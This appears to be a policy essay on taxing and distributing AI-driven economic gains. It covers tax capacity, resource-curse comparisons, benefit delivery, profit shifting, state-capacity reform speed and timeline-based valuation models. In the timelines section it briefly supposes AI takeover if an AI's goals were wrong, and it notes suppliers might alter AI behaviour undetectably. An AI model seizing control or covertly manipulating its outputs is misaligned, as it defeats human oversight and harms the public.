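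They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. If an investor would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year and earns 30%, the government could in theory take most of the other 22 points without losing the data centre. In practice, it is hard to know how much of the 30% is rent, because some of it may be a fair reward for backing a project that could easily have failed. To show how much is rent, a tax office needs the company's accounts, economists who can estimate a normal return for that kind of risk, and lawyers who can defend the estimate in court.

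To tax a foreign AI provider, a country must be able to find out about its sales and make it register and pay. If a student in Ghana subscribes to an American chatbot, for example, Ghana's tax authority has to know about the sale. Many countries already make foreign streaming services register and pay value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses can reclaim on what they buy. Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, could work the same way. They would exempt businesses during this stage, because taxing a hospital's or a factory's use of AI would discourage adoption.

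Taxes on computing hardware or robots would discourage investment more directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of these proposals, adds that sceptics doubt officials could define a robot for tax purposes. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reports that the IMF proposes no special tax on AI but thinks tax systems must adapt.

Korinek and Lockwood reserve hardware taxes mainly for a later stage, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and people's spending is a small part of the economy. Society would then have to choose how much of the growing AI capital to "harvest" each year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. The exact figure means little, because a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption raises it to about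 11%.

### Who can collect

Poor countries collect much less tax than rich ones, and from different sources. The averages below, for 2023, come from OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

| Country group | Tax revenue as a share of GDP | Largest source on average |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 31% | Income taxes and social security contributions |
| Middle-income | 19% | Taxes on goods and services |
| Low-income | 13% | Taxes on goods and services |

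Falling wages would therefore do less direct damage to public revenue in poor countries, which already depend on the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Where most people are very poor, income tax is in effect a payroll tax on government employees. But poor countries collect consumption taxes badly. The IMF and World Bank's *Principles for Effective and Efficient Support for Domestic Resource Mobilization (DRM)* (2026) estimates that unpaid VAT costs low-income countries an average of 3% of GDP. Both organizations think these countries could raise another 5% of GDP in tax, and a further 1% to 2% if their institutions improved.

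Better administration accounts for only part of the revenue gap between rich and poor countries. Countries about a third of the way from the top in the strength of their tax administration collect 1.7% of GDP more than countries a third of the way from the bottom, according to *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (Lawder 2026). Politics also affects how much countries collect. Total government revenue is 52.4% of GDP in France and 30.4% in the United States, according to Mappr's *Mapped*, though the United States is widely thought capable of collecting more.

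Tax revenue from AI depends on how much of the gain a government can reach and the rate at which it taxes that part, so differences between countries in the two multiply. Suppose AI adds 20 to a GDP of 100 in each of two countries. Country A's tax office can reach 90% of the gain and taxes that part at 25%, which raises 4.5. Country B's can reach only 40%, because much of the gain goes to unregistered businesses or to companies that hide their profits, and exemptions reduce the effective rate on that part to 8%, so it raises 0.64.

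| | Gain from AI | Part the tax office can reach | Tax rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 18 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Country B | 20 | 8 | 8% | 0.64 |

Country A raises seven times as much as Country B from the same gain. Country B would raise 2 if it copied only A's tax rate, and 1.44 if it copied only A's tax office.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be for the United States to fund a broad payment worth 11% of GDP out of the income from automation. If the government captures about 15% of that income, AI has to be roughly five to seven times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it can do. If the government captures 33%, about 3.2 times is enough. Each doubling of the captured share lowers the requirement by about 37%, so a given increase in the share helps most when the share is low. The model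 is a stress test, not a forecast, and assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

A government can also capture income by owning assets. Nayebi gives Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models, since both have large public investment funds. Such a fund needs honest managers more than thousands of tax inspectors, but it also needs initial money to invest.

### What oil money did

The closest precedent for a large AI windfall is a country discovering oil. Some countries have grown rich on natural resources and others have stagnated. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Institutions and the Resource Curse* attributes the difference to institutions. Under "producer friendly" institutions, ambitious people do best by running productive businesses, and resource income adds to growth. Under "grabber friendly" institutions, they do better by fighting over the windfall, so more resources can leave the country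 poorer.

Their test, published in 2006, lets the effect of resources on growth vary with the quality of institutions. In simplified form:

growth = a × resources + b × (resources × institutional quality) + other factors

If the effect of natural resources on growth is a + b × institutional quality, with a negative and b positive, resources harm growth where quality is below −a / b and help where it is above. With made-up values of −10 for a and 20 for b, the threshold would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mehlum and colleagues found that institutions were decisive, contradicting influential earlier work by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner.

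Norway and Nigeria are the usual examples. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. Since the 1970s, a public board has set the oil price used to calculate this tax, so a company can't shrink its taxable profits in Norway by selling cheaply to its own foreign subsidiary. The state saves its oil income in a fund, and a 2001 rule limits what ministers may spend from it to its expected return, which the government now estimates at 3% a year.

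Nigeria began saving some of its oil income in an account in 2004, but the account had a weak legal basis and state governors pressed for their share. The balance fell from about $20 billion at the start of 2009 to less than $4 billion by the middle of 2010, partly because the oil price had crashed. In 2014 the governor of the central bank told senators that the state-owned oil company had failed to hand over about $20 billion, and the president suspended him. Nigeria's government now has revenue of 10.6% of GDP, compared with 59.5% in Norway.

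But comparing Norway with Nigeria exaggerates what institutions can do. Norway produces at least as much oil as Nigeria and has about a fortieth of the people. Norway's entire oil fund, divided among Nigerians, would come to less than $10,000 each, so even perfect management could not have made Nigeria as rich as Norway.

Later researchers questioned whether the resource curse exists. In *The resource curse revisited and revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) object to the usual measure of resource wealth, resource exports as a share of the economy. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, the one with a $20 billion economy scores 50% and the one with a $500 billion economy scores 2%. The first looks richer in resources only because the rest of its economy is smaller, which may be the result of bad government. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that dependence on resources had no effect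 on growth, and that having more resources in the ground increased it.

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, replied that this alternative measure has a similar flaw, because the World Bank's estimates of underground wealth are proportional to a country's current earnings from extraction, which also depend on how well the country is run. They also found a data error and weak statistical methods in the earlier paper. The dispute leaves the average effect of resources uncertain. It casts less doubt on the narrower claim that good institutions help a country use a windfall well, although comparisons between countries can't firmly establish that either.

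Like oil, AI could produce large profits with few workers, which is why Drago and Laine fear that rulers will neglect their people. But Norway could tax oil profits at 78% because companies had to drill where the oil was, while an AI company can serve Norwegians from almost anywhere and register its most valuable software in a low-tax country. AI can also make businesses across the economy more productive, whereas oil mostly brings in money. A country might therefore gain a lot from AI without its government collecting a windfall.

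### Getting the money to people

A government that has raised the money still has to get it to the right people. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that poorer countries have weaker safety nets and many informal workers, whose jobs may not be on record if they lose them.

Rich countries can also fail to get money to people quickly. In spring 2020, new unemployment claims in the United States rose from about 200,000 a week to around six million. State unemployment offices, several of which ran on decades-old software, built up huge backlogs, and many people waited weeks or months for money. New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

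The old systems also limited what Congress could offer. Some legislators wanted benefits to replace a fixed share of each worker's wages, but many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to calculate it. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned at work.

Meanwhile, the federal tax agency sent relief payments to tens of millions of people within about three weeks of the law passing, using bank details it already had from earlier tax refunds. Both cases happened in the same country, with the same wealth and general competence, so the difference came from the records and software of particular agencies.

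Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, also moved quickly. In April 2020 it began paying informal workers through their mobile phones, using the electoral roll to check who they were. People without a phone or a voter card missed out, and the payments were small because the government had little money.

Poor delivery would widen the gap in the two-country example. If 95% of Country A's AI revenue reached the people it was meant for, they would receive about 4.3. If 60% of Country B's did, its recipients would get 0.38, about an eleventh as much.

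AI may give governments more time than the pandemic did. The United States lost about 14% of its jobs in April 2020 alone, whereas Wenger estimates that a similar share of working hours would be lost over 15 years. But AI could remove some jobs permanently, and most American states pay unemployment benefit for no more than 26 weeks. Jennifer Pahlka and Cass Madison, who work on improving government technology, warn in StateScoop's *States have a chance to finally fix their benefits systems* that displaced workers could bring back the backlogs of claims. They think small teams of officials with AI tools could update benefits systems in days instead of months, if procurement rules allow it.

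### When the profits are abroad

Now suppose that 70% of the gain in each country goes to foreign AI companies, and neither country can tax it. Country A can then reach 90% of the remaining 6, and its revenue falls from 4.5 to 1.35. To get back to 4.5, it would need an 83% tax rate on the gains it can reach. Country A still collects seven times as much as Country B, but neither has much revenue to share.

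In late 2025 the IMF asked roughly 50 experts to simulate the effects of AI on public finances. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026) reports that the countries most at risk were those that use AI but don't develop it, which is nearly every country except the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) warns that countries outside the AI supply chain may have no gains to spend on supporting displaced workers.

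If AI is cheap, a local insurer that uses it keeps most of the benefit, and its own government can tax the extra profit. Competition between AI suppliers therefore matters more to countries that import AI than to the United States. In Nayebi's model, concentrated AI markets make a broad payment easier to fund because they produce larger profits, but this helps only a government that can tax those profits.

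Companies can also move profits after earning them. An AI company might assign ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then have its other subsidiaries pay high fees to use it. Those other subsidiaries would report lower taxable profits, even in countries where they had millions of customers. Multinationals relocate profits and investment to reduce their tax bills, according to IMF research described in Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that taxing capital would often require international cooperation, because capital moves much more easily than workers do.

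In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a two-part plan for taxing multinationals. One part was a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, which makes tax havens less attractive but mostly leaves the right to tax profits with the same countries. The other part applied to the largest companies and would have let countries tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales, divided according to where the customers are.

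The second part would have raised little for a small country. If a hypothetical AI company had sales of $100 billion and profits of $40 billion, governments could divide the right to tax $7.5 billion of that profit. A country with 2% of the sales could tax $150 million of it, which would raise $37.5 million at a 25% rate. An ordinary VAT of 15% would raise $150 million if half of the sales there were to consumers. The VAT is simpler and raises four times as much, but local customers would probably bear most of it, so it captures less of the foreign company's profit.

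Even this modest plan stalled, and the United States withdrew its support in January 2025. Some countries had meanwhile introduced their own taxes on the revenue of large digital companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada has a very capable tax authority, but that did not protect it from pressure by a trading partner on which its economy depends. A poorer country would usually have even less bargaining power.

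A government can still benefit from AI profits it can't tax if it owns shares in the companies that earn them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, so Norwegians already receive some of the profits from AI. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public investment funds partly because they act as insurance, paying out more if AI transforms the economy. But a government with heavy debts can't easily set aside money to invest. Share prices can also collapse, and Georgieva warns that a fall in AI stocks could spread losses around the world.

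AI companies could instead promise in advance to share exceptional profits, through an agreement called a windfall clause. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so it is easier to obtain then. It may be hard to enforce once the profits arrive, because shareholders and the company's home government would both have reasons to resist sending the money abroad.

Sharing the gains across borders could also give corrupt governments an income that, like oil money, doesn't depend on their people. Paying people directly, as Togo did by phone, would leave less for officials to steal, but only if the government didn't block the payments.

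## Whether capacity can be built in time, and whether AI can supply it

A country with a weak tax office and unreliable benefit payments may still have time to improve them before AI transforms its economy. Most developing countries have improved their overall state capacity very slowly, if at all. A few have done so much faster, and many governments have built a single good agency in one to three years. AI could speed up some of this work, but results in practice have been mixed, and laws and politics often hold an agency back more than a lack of tools does.

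### How fast countries have improved

Few poor countries have long records of how well their governments worked, so Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps*, estimated progress from present-day scores. They compare this to working out how fast a tree has grown, for which its height and age are enough because it started from nothing. For each country, they assumed that the government was as weak at independence as Somalia's is now:

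years to reach Singapore's level = years since independence × (Singapore's score − country's score) / (country's score − Somalia's score)

On the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, Haiti, which became independent in 1804, would need about 640 years. Nigeria would need 111 and India 63. On an index of how efficiently governments use their resources, Haiti would need 4,080 years.

Pritchett and colleagues present these figures as arithmetic rather than forecasts, and they depend heavily on the date of independence. The Republic of Congo scores slightly lower than Haiti on government effectiveness but would need only 158 years, because it became independent only in 1960.

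In a later paper, *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (2016), the same researchers, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, used recorded trends instead. They scored 102 developing countries from 0 to 10 by averaging three indexes, which partly measure governance quality because they include ratings of corruption and the rule of law. They counted a score above 6.5, slightly better than Uruguay's, as strong. Only eight countries reached it: South Korea, Chile, Singapore, the Bahamas and four small oil states. Scores had fallen since 1996 in 70 of the 102, including China and India. Bangladesh was improving, but at its recent pace it would need 244 years to become strong. Guatemala was getting worse, and even if it began to improve faster than nine in ten of the other countries, it would not become strong until 2108.

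These waits are very sensitive to small errors. Bangladesh's score rose by about 0.013 points a year. If the true figure were 0.03, the wait would be 108 years instead of 244. The 102 countries also do not include Georgia, one of the fastest reformers of the period.

Some researchers think this picture is too bleak. The Center for Global Development's *Results Not Receipts* argues that institutions can change faster than the usual indicators suggest. A 2010 Brookings Institution article reported that nearly a third of countries had changed significantly on at least one of the World Bank's six governance indicators within a decade. But about half of those changes were declines, and with six indicators per country, a change in one is not very surprising.

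The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011) estimated what the best reformers achieved in the twentieth century. It looked at how long they took to get from the level of a fragile state such as Haiti to that of a functioning one such as Ghana:

| Area | Fastest 20 countries | Single fastest country |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 20 years | 12 years |
| Control of corruption | 27 years | 16 years |
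| Rule of law | 41 years | 17 years |

Even at the record pace, a state as weak as Haiti in 2026 would not have a bureaucracy like Ghana's until 2038, or comparable rule of law until 2043. Ghana is still far below what Andrews and colleagues call strong. Whether 2038 is too late depends on when AI transforms the economy and on how much of the new capacity would survive.

### Copying the form of a good institution

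Progress has been slow despite decades of reform efforts by governments and donors. Pritchett and colleagues attribute this partly to isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations for copying the form of a successful institution without its function.

Mozambique reformed its public finances after its civil war, with new budget laws and a modern computer system. On a standard assessment, it scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But its average grade was a B for laws and procedures and a C for what officials actually did. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they lacked.

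Mimicry can last because those who practise it benefit. A donor can check in an afternoon whether a country has passed a law, but may need years to check whether officials follow it. Staff who stick to an imported procedure are also less likely to be blamed than staff who try something new. Pritchett and colleagues add that donors often make things worse through "premature load bearing", giving a weak organisation tasks before it can handle them. When it fails, it may lose some of the capacity it had.

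Governments have many opportunities for mimicry in AI policy. A government could copy the name, legal mandate and website of Britain's AI Security Institute without hiring anyone who can test a model. Its score might even rise on a readiness index that gives points for having an AI plan.

### The countries that were fast

In the 1950s, South Korea's government filled only about 4% of its higher entry-level posts by examination. After a military coup in 1961, the new rulers raised this to about a fifth. They set up a national tax office in 1966, and revenue rose by more than half in the office's first year. North Korea was a constant threat and American aid was shrinking, so the rulers had strong reasons to want a working treasury. This fits Besley and Persson's argument that the threat of war leads rulers to invest in state capacity.

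Singapore began from a better position, because it inherited a British colonial civil service and had only one city to run. In 1960 it gave corruption investigators the power to examine suspects' bank accounts. Its new housing board built more than 50,000 flats in five years, about twice as many as its predecessor built in 32 years.

Estonia regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991. By 2002 people could file taxes online and carry a digital identity card, and government databases could exchange records. Estonia had only about 1.4 million people and few old computer systems to replace, and its politicians wanted to join the European Union, which required a modern administration.

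Georgia moved fastest. In 2003, when drivers could hardly cross the capital without paying a bribe, protesters forced out the president in the Rose Revolution. *Police Reform in Georgia* (Osmanov, 2020) describes how the new government dismissed about 15,000 police officers, half of the force, in 2004. The government raised pay nine- or tenfold and recruited by open examination. Undercover agents then broke traffic rules in front of the new officers and offered them bribes. Officers who accepted went to prison, while those who refused could get a bonus.

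Georgia had almost no traffic police for about a month. The reformers had considered replacing them gradually, but they expected the existing officers to corrupt any new recruits, according to a World Bank book, *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*. They also believed that the old traffic police did nothing for road safety, which made this branch unusually easy to replace. The criminal police, whose work takes more skill, kept about a third of their officers. Dismissing every judge or tax auditor at once would be riskier still.

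Georgia's tax office replaced its staff gradually. Akitoby (2018), in *Improving Tax Collection, Raising Tax Revenue and Lessons in Tax Reform*, reports that the country cut the number of taxes from 21 to 7 and introduced electronic filing. Government revenue rose from 10.9% of GDP in 2003 to 24.2% in 2008 (USAID, 2023). Akitoby also describes reforms in Cambodia, Guyana, Liberia and Ukraine. The five reforms took two to seven years and raised revenue by an average of at least 1% of GDP a year, and the gains lasted for the next five years. But Akitoby chose these countries because they had succeeded, so a typical reform would probably achieve less.

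Georgia built state capacity much faster than it built limits on how its rulers could use it. The reformed police violently broke up opposition protests in 2007 and used excessive force against protesters again in 2009 and 2011. The next government promised to keep politics out of policing but used the police against its predecessors. Public trust in the police fell from 67% in 2011 to 47% in 2019. The World Bank (2012) praised Georgia's progress against corruption but listed proper checks and balances among the work still to do.

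All four governments had an urgent reason to reform and faced unusually weak opposition. Many other countries have had wars, revolutions or popular new leaders without getting better administrations, so these cases show that fast reform is possible without showing that it is likely.

### What a government can build in three years

General capacity is slow to build because it depends on many people changing how they work. A country's courts need thousands of judges and clerks, and people have to believe that suing is worth the trouble. The United States passed a law in 1883 to hire federal officials on merit, but it covered only about a tenth of posts at first and took about two decades to reach half.

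A government can build narrow capacity, such as a single agency or register, much faster, because it can hire a small new team and give it one job.

| What the government built | Work began | First use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for US agencies to hire AI specialists directly | October 2023 | December 2023 | 2 months |
| Direct File, an online tax-filing tool in the US | May 2023 | Early 2024 | Under a year |
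| Britain's AI Security Institute | April 2023 | Published its first model tests in May 2024 | 13 months |
| Aadhaar, India's identity register | Early 2009 | Issued its first number in September 2010 | About 20 months |

A system can still be incomplete and unreliable after its first use. Aadhaar did not reach a billion people until 2016, and some poor Indians lost food rations when the system failed to recognise their fingerprints.

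The power to hire directly let agencies skip some of the usual steps in recruiting AI specialists, but Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, reports that the hiring drive fell short of expectations. Many agencies did not know what they would use AI for, because contractors had run their systems for years.

Narrow capacity can disappear quickly too. The American tax agency built Direct File with its own staff, and 90% of surveyed users rated the 2024 pilot excellent or above average. The Trump administration cancelled Direct File after its second tax season.

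A few narrow projects are therefore more realistic than general civil service reform for a weak state that expects AI to transform its economy within ten years. A payments register, for example, would help the state compensate people who lose their jobs, though it would not help someone whose employer ignores a court order.

### What AI has done in public offices

AI might shorten the time it takes to build capacity by doing some of what trained officials do now. Tax audits are a good test because a tax office can measure the evasion it finds.

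*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Senegal's tax authority. Inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and a formula that scored each firm's risk chose the other half. The formula's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' did. Inspectors were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out, and using the formula did not reduce corruption. Bachas and colleagues think the inspectors' expertise and the complexity of the task help explain the result.

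The formula was much simpler than today's AI, but Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. In a country where many firms keep poor records, an experienced inspector may know things about them that aren't in any database.

Algorithms seem to do better where records are good. Italian data on sole traders suggest that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm could raise detected evasion by as much as 39%. In Ecuador, the tax authority identified businesses that had claimed deductions for purchases from fake suppliers. Within three months these businesses paid back $20.6 million, an increase of 81%, according to the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research network. The IGC also describes an Indian state where a model identified fake firms accurately, but inspections based on it did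 not necessarily lead to more enforcement.

Newer trials cover other tasks. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial in Paraguay of an algorithm that predicts which importers are evading tax. The trial is due to run until September 2026. The research network J-PAL lists projects to build a property tax register in the Democratic Republic of Congo and to value homes from photographs in Pakistan. Valuing homes may suit AI better than choosing audits, because a photograph contains much of the relevant information. Despite its earlier speed, Georgia's revenue service had supplied data for only a prototype of an AI audit tool by December 2025, according to the World Bank (2025).

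Governments themselves report larger gains. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a Brazilian system that looks for fraud in public purchasing and has cut audit times from 400 days to 8. A South Korean tool reduced the time officials spend preparing purchasing documents by 70%. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so other changes may account for part of the gains.

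Saving time also doesn't guarantee a better service. In late 2024, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the business department found that staff there saved time too, but found no evidence that this had made them more productive.

The OECD surveyed 36 of its members, not including the United States and Germany, about the two years to December 2024. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how governments use the latest AI agents, but they show which steps governments tend to take first.

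| Practice | Share of the 36 countries |
|---|---|
| Use AI in at least one area of government | 97% |
| Use AI in internal processes | 86% |
| Use AI in public services | 75% |
| Use AI in policymaking | 36% |
| Require a risk assessment before using an AI system | 39% |
| Audit AI systems after putting them into use | 31% |
| Measure the effect of any use of AI | 28% |

Nearly all of these countries also have a strategy for AI in government. Some of these strategies may be isomorphic mimicry in rich countries, since a strategy is much easier to produce than an audit. Half of the governments told the OECD that evidence of possible savings influences their decisions to adopt AI, but far fewer check whether they achieve those savings.

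### Why governments may fall behind companies

Lizka Vaintrob argues in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the American government is adopting AI more slowly than companies, and that the gap will probably widen. Job advertisements in the private sector were four times as likely to involve AI as those in the public sector. The defence department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, with civilian agencies far behind.

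Some of the causes are practical, such as old computer systems, scattered data and a shortage of technical staff. Officials also have little incentive to try new tools, because they get much more blame for a failure than credit for a success.

Vaintrob points out that a constant delay can mean a growing gap in capability. Suppose an agency always uses AI that is 21 months behind what companies use. At the pace METR estimated, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles three times in that period. When companies have AI that can complete an eight-hour task, the agency's AI can complete a one-hour task. After another 21 months, the companies' AI can complete a 64-hour task and the agency's can complete an eight-hour task.

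A slow start could also lead to a dangerous rush. After a crisis, an agency might hand important work to AI within weeks, with little testing and few staff who understand it. By then the systems would be more powerful, and perhaps only a few companies would sell them, so the government would have less bargaining power. A supplier might also influence the systems' behavior in ways officials could not detect. Vaintrob therefore wants agencies to start early with low-risk uses and hire people who can test the products. She also suggests that AI experts outside government form standby teams that could join the government in an emergency.

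In her other scenario, "state capacity collapse", the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. She suggests preparing for this with independent auditors of AI companies, stronger institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, and safety rules that the companies adopt themselves. These would be weak substitutes for a working government, because a private auditor, for example, cannot fine a company or seize its computers.

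In 2026, however, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models within days, which took legal power and political will more than advanced AI. Vaintrob's concern still applies to the next step, when officials have to judge whether a model is safe enough to bring back.

### Rigid rules

Pahlka argues that better tools would not be enough because rules would stop agencies from using them well. She describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which each layer of an administration interprets a sensible law more strictly than the layer above, because nobody wants to be responsible for an exception.

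A federal law on computer security, for example, gives agencies a list of about 300 safeguards. Engineers are supposed to choose the ones that suit each system, but managers who don't understand the technology feel safest demanding all 300. This can add months or years to a project and leave less time for testing whether the system is secure.

The same could happen to rules for AI. In 2023 the Biden administration told agencies to consult the public about some uses of AI. Making a federal regulation through the usual public comment process takes four years on average, and by then the technology in question would be out of date.

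AI could help simplify the rules themselves. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a 2026 interview, Pahlka gives the example of New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which has 7,119 pages of active regulations. An AI system could find the overlaps and draft a much shorter version much faster than people could. But legislators and officials would still have to adopt it, and she has learned that almost every bad rule benefits somebody. Legislators may also have agreed on detailed procedures because they could not agree on the programme's purpose.

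This limits the obsolescence argument that AI will make the skills of trained officials too cheap to give any country an advantage. A government could rent an AI that is excellent at drafting laws and still be unable to change the law.

Pahlka helped start the Recoding America Fund, which launched in autumn 2025 and aims to raise $120 million to spend over six years. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government* describes the fund's four priorities: recruiting and keeping good staff, freeing them for useful work, getting suitable technology, and testing policies in practice so that agencies can correct them. The fund makes grants to organisations that help governments and also supports some states directly. In North Carolina, the legislature asked for a complete redesign of the state's civil service, and the fund has paid for fellows to work on the proposal.

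If the fund reaches its target and divides the money equally among the 50 states, each would get about $400,000 a year. That could pay for a few experts to redesign a hiring system but not for the staff to run it, so the fund depends on states copying what works. Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the fund but wanted to know more precisely which problems it would address.

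Pahlka's argument fits the United States better than Haiti, where the government lacks trained staff and reliable records as well as good rules. Removing rules also has risks. Pahlka herself warns that a badly designed civil service reform could let each new administration replace many officials and leave the rest afraid to object. Georgia's reformers faced few such constraints in 2004, and by 2007 their government was using its new police against the opposition.

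## What capacity built now is worth under persistence and reset

A reform completed before AI transforms the economy can be useful even if its benefits don't last. Suppose a country spends five years building a payments register, and a few years later AI changes its economy so much that nobody needs the register any more. On the reset model, having built the register gives the country no advantage from then on. But for several years people would have received their benefits on time, and the government could have used the register to pay workers who lost their jobs during the upheaval.

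### Three sources of value

State capacity built now can bring ordinary benefits until the transition, help a country handle the transition better, and leave it with an advantage afterwards. The carry-over share is the fraction of a pre-transition advantage that remains after the transition. It is zero under a full reset and one under full persistence.

value = benefits before the transition + better-handled transition + (carry-over share × advantage afterwards)

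The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. The transition comes in year 3, 8 or 20, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. A project is worth nothing until it matures. After that it yields 1 a year until the transition, 10 for helping the country handle the transition better, and 50 times the carry-over share for the period afterwards. For a project that takes five years to mature, with a carry-over share of one half, the results are:

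| Transition comes in | Chance | Benefits before it | Better-handled transition | Carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 8 | 40% | 3 | 10 | 25 | 38 |
| Year 20 | 30% | 15 | 10 | 25 | 50 |

Weighting each total by its chance gives an expected value of 30.2. Under a full reset, the carried-over amounts disappear and the project is worth 12.7. The same calculation for faster and slower projects gives:

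| Time to mature | Full reset | Carry-over share of one half | Full persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18.1 | 43.1 | 68.1 |
| 5 years | 12.7 | 30.2 | 47.7 |
| 10 years | 6.0 | 13.5 | 21.0 |

If half of the capacity persists instead of none, the five-year project is about 2.4 times as valuable. Finishing a project in five years instead of ten makes it 2.1 to 2.3 times as valuable. Build time therefore matters about as much as persistence, and a government has much more control over build time.

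This favours narrow projects, such as a single agency or register, which governments have often built in one to three years. In the example, a two-year project would be worth as much as a five-year one even if all its benefits were 30% smaller, and as much as a ten-year one even if they were about two-thirds smaller. General civil service reform can still be the better choice, but only if its benefits are several times as large.

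Cost also affects which projects are worth doing. If each project cost 10, the five-year one would be worthwhile even under a full reset, but the ten-year one only if at least 27% of its advantage carried over.

The figure of 50 is the least well supported. Someone who expects the world after the transition to be vastly richer might use 500 instead, which would make a carry-over share of 5% worth as much as a share of one half is in this example. Someone who thinks nobody can predict which institutions will help in that world might use zero, as Vaintrob and West do by default. The example also treats an unfinished project as worthless. A tax office with half its new inspectors is probably worth something, though a weak agency that takes on too much too early can end up worse than before.

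### When the transition might come

The chances in the example are invented too, but real forecasts give a similar range. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

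Ord also reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

Kokotajlo's forecast implies that a six-year reform that began in January 2027 would have about a 37% chance of being ready before such AI arrives, and a ten-year reform about a 24% chance. The six-year reform would finish in January 2033, when the next US presidential term ends. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project has about an 80% chance of being ready in time, and a ten-year project slightly more than 50%. The invented chances of 70% and 30% fall between those implied by the two forecasts.

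These forecasts date from the spring of 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast is about what AI can do. AI's effects on government and the economy might come later, which would leave more time for slow reforms. But Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin improving itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. If that happens, even a two-year project might finish too late.

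Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may undervalue slow projects. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also expects the world to be less familiar if the transition comes later. By 2035 the leading companies, the main AI techniques and the balance of power between the United States and China could all be different, so he is less keen on plans that depend on today's details. Narrow projects therefore suit an early transition, but general capacity is more useful in a late one. For example, a rule written around the current AI companies might be useless by 2035, while a competent civil service could write a new one.

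The example assumes that a better-handled transition is worth the same whenever it happens. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, gives reasons to doubt this. It separates work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that improves the future if no takeover happens. The second kind is worth:

improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

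A reform that would improve the future by 10 if there is no takeover is worth 6 when the chance of avoiding one is 60%, and 8 when it is 80%. The researchers expect a takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later, since people will know more about preventing it, so they think this kind of reform probably has the most effect if the transition is more than ten years away. Improving tax administration and benefit systems is mostly work of this kind. Setting up a body that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour is partly takeover prevention, which the researchers consider most effective if AI arrives in two to ten years.

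Assuming no takeover, two of the researchers also estimated how good the future would be depending on when AI could do all AI research. Both rated 2035 above 2027 (by 29% and 54%) and above 2045 (by 93% and 58%). They rated 2027 lower mainly because a few people might seize extreme power, and 2045 lower because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the order, so the estimates are better evidence that many things depend on the date than that any particular date is best.

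The note also forecasts that AI will improve more slowly after a late start than after an early one. A slower transition would probably leave more institutions intact, so persistence would be more likely if the transition came late. If the carry-over share were a quarter for a transition in year 8 and three quarters for one in year 20, the ten-year project would be worth 17.3 instead of 13.5, and the five-year project would be worth 29.0 instead of 30.2. Slow reform would still be worth less than fast reform, but the gap would be smaller.

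### Work that can't wait for better AI

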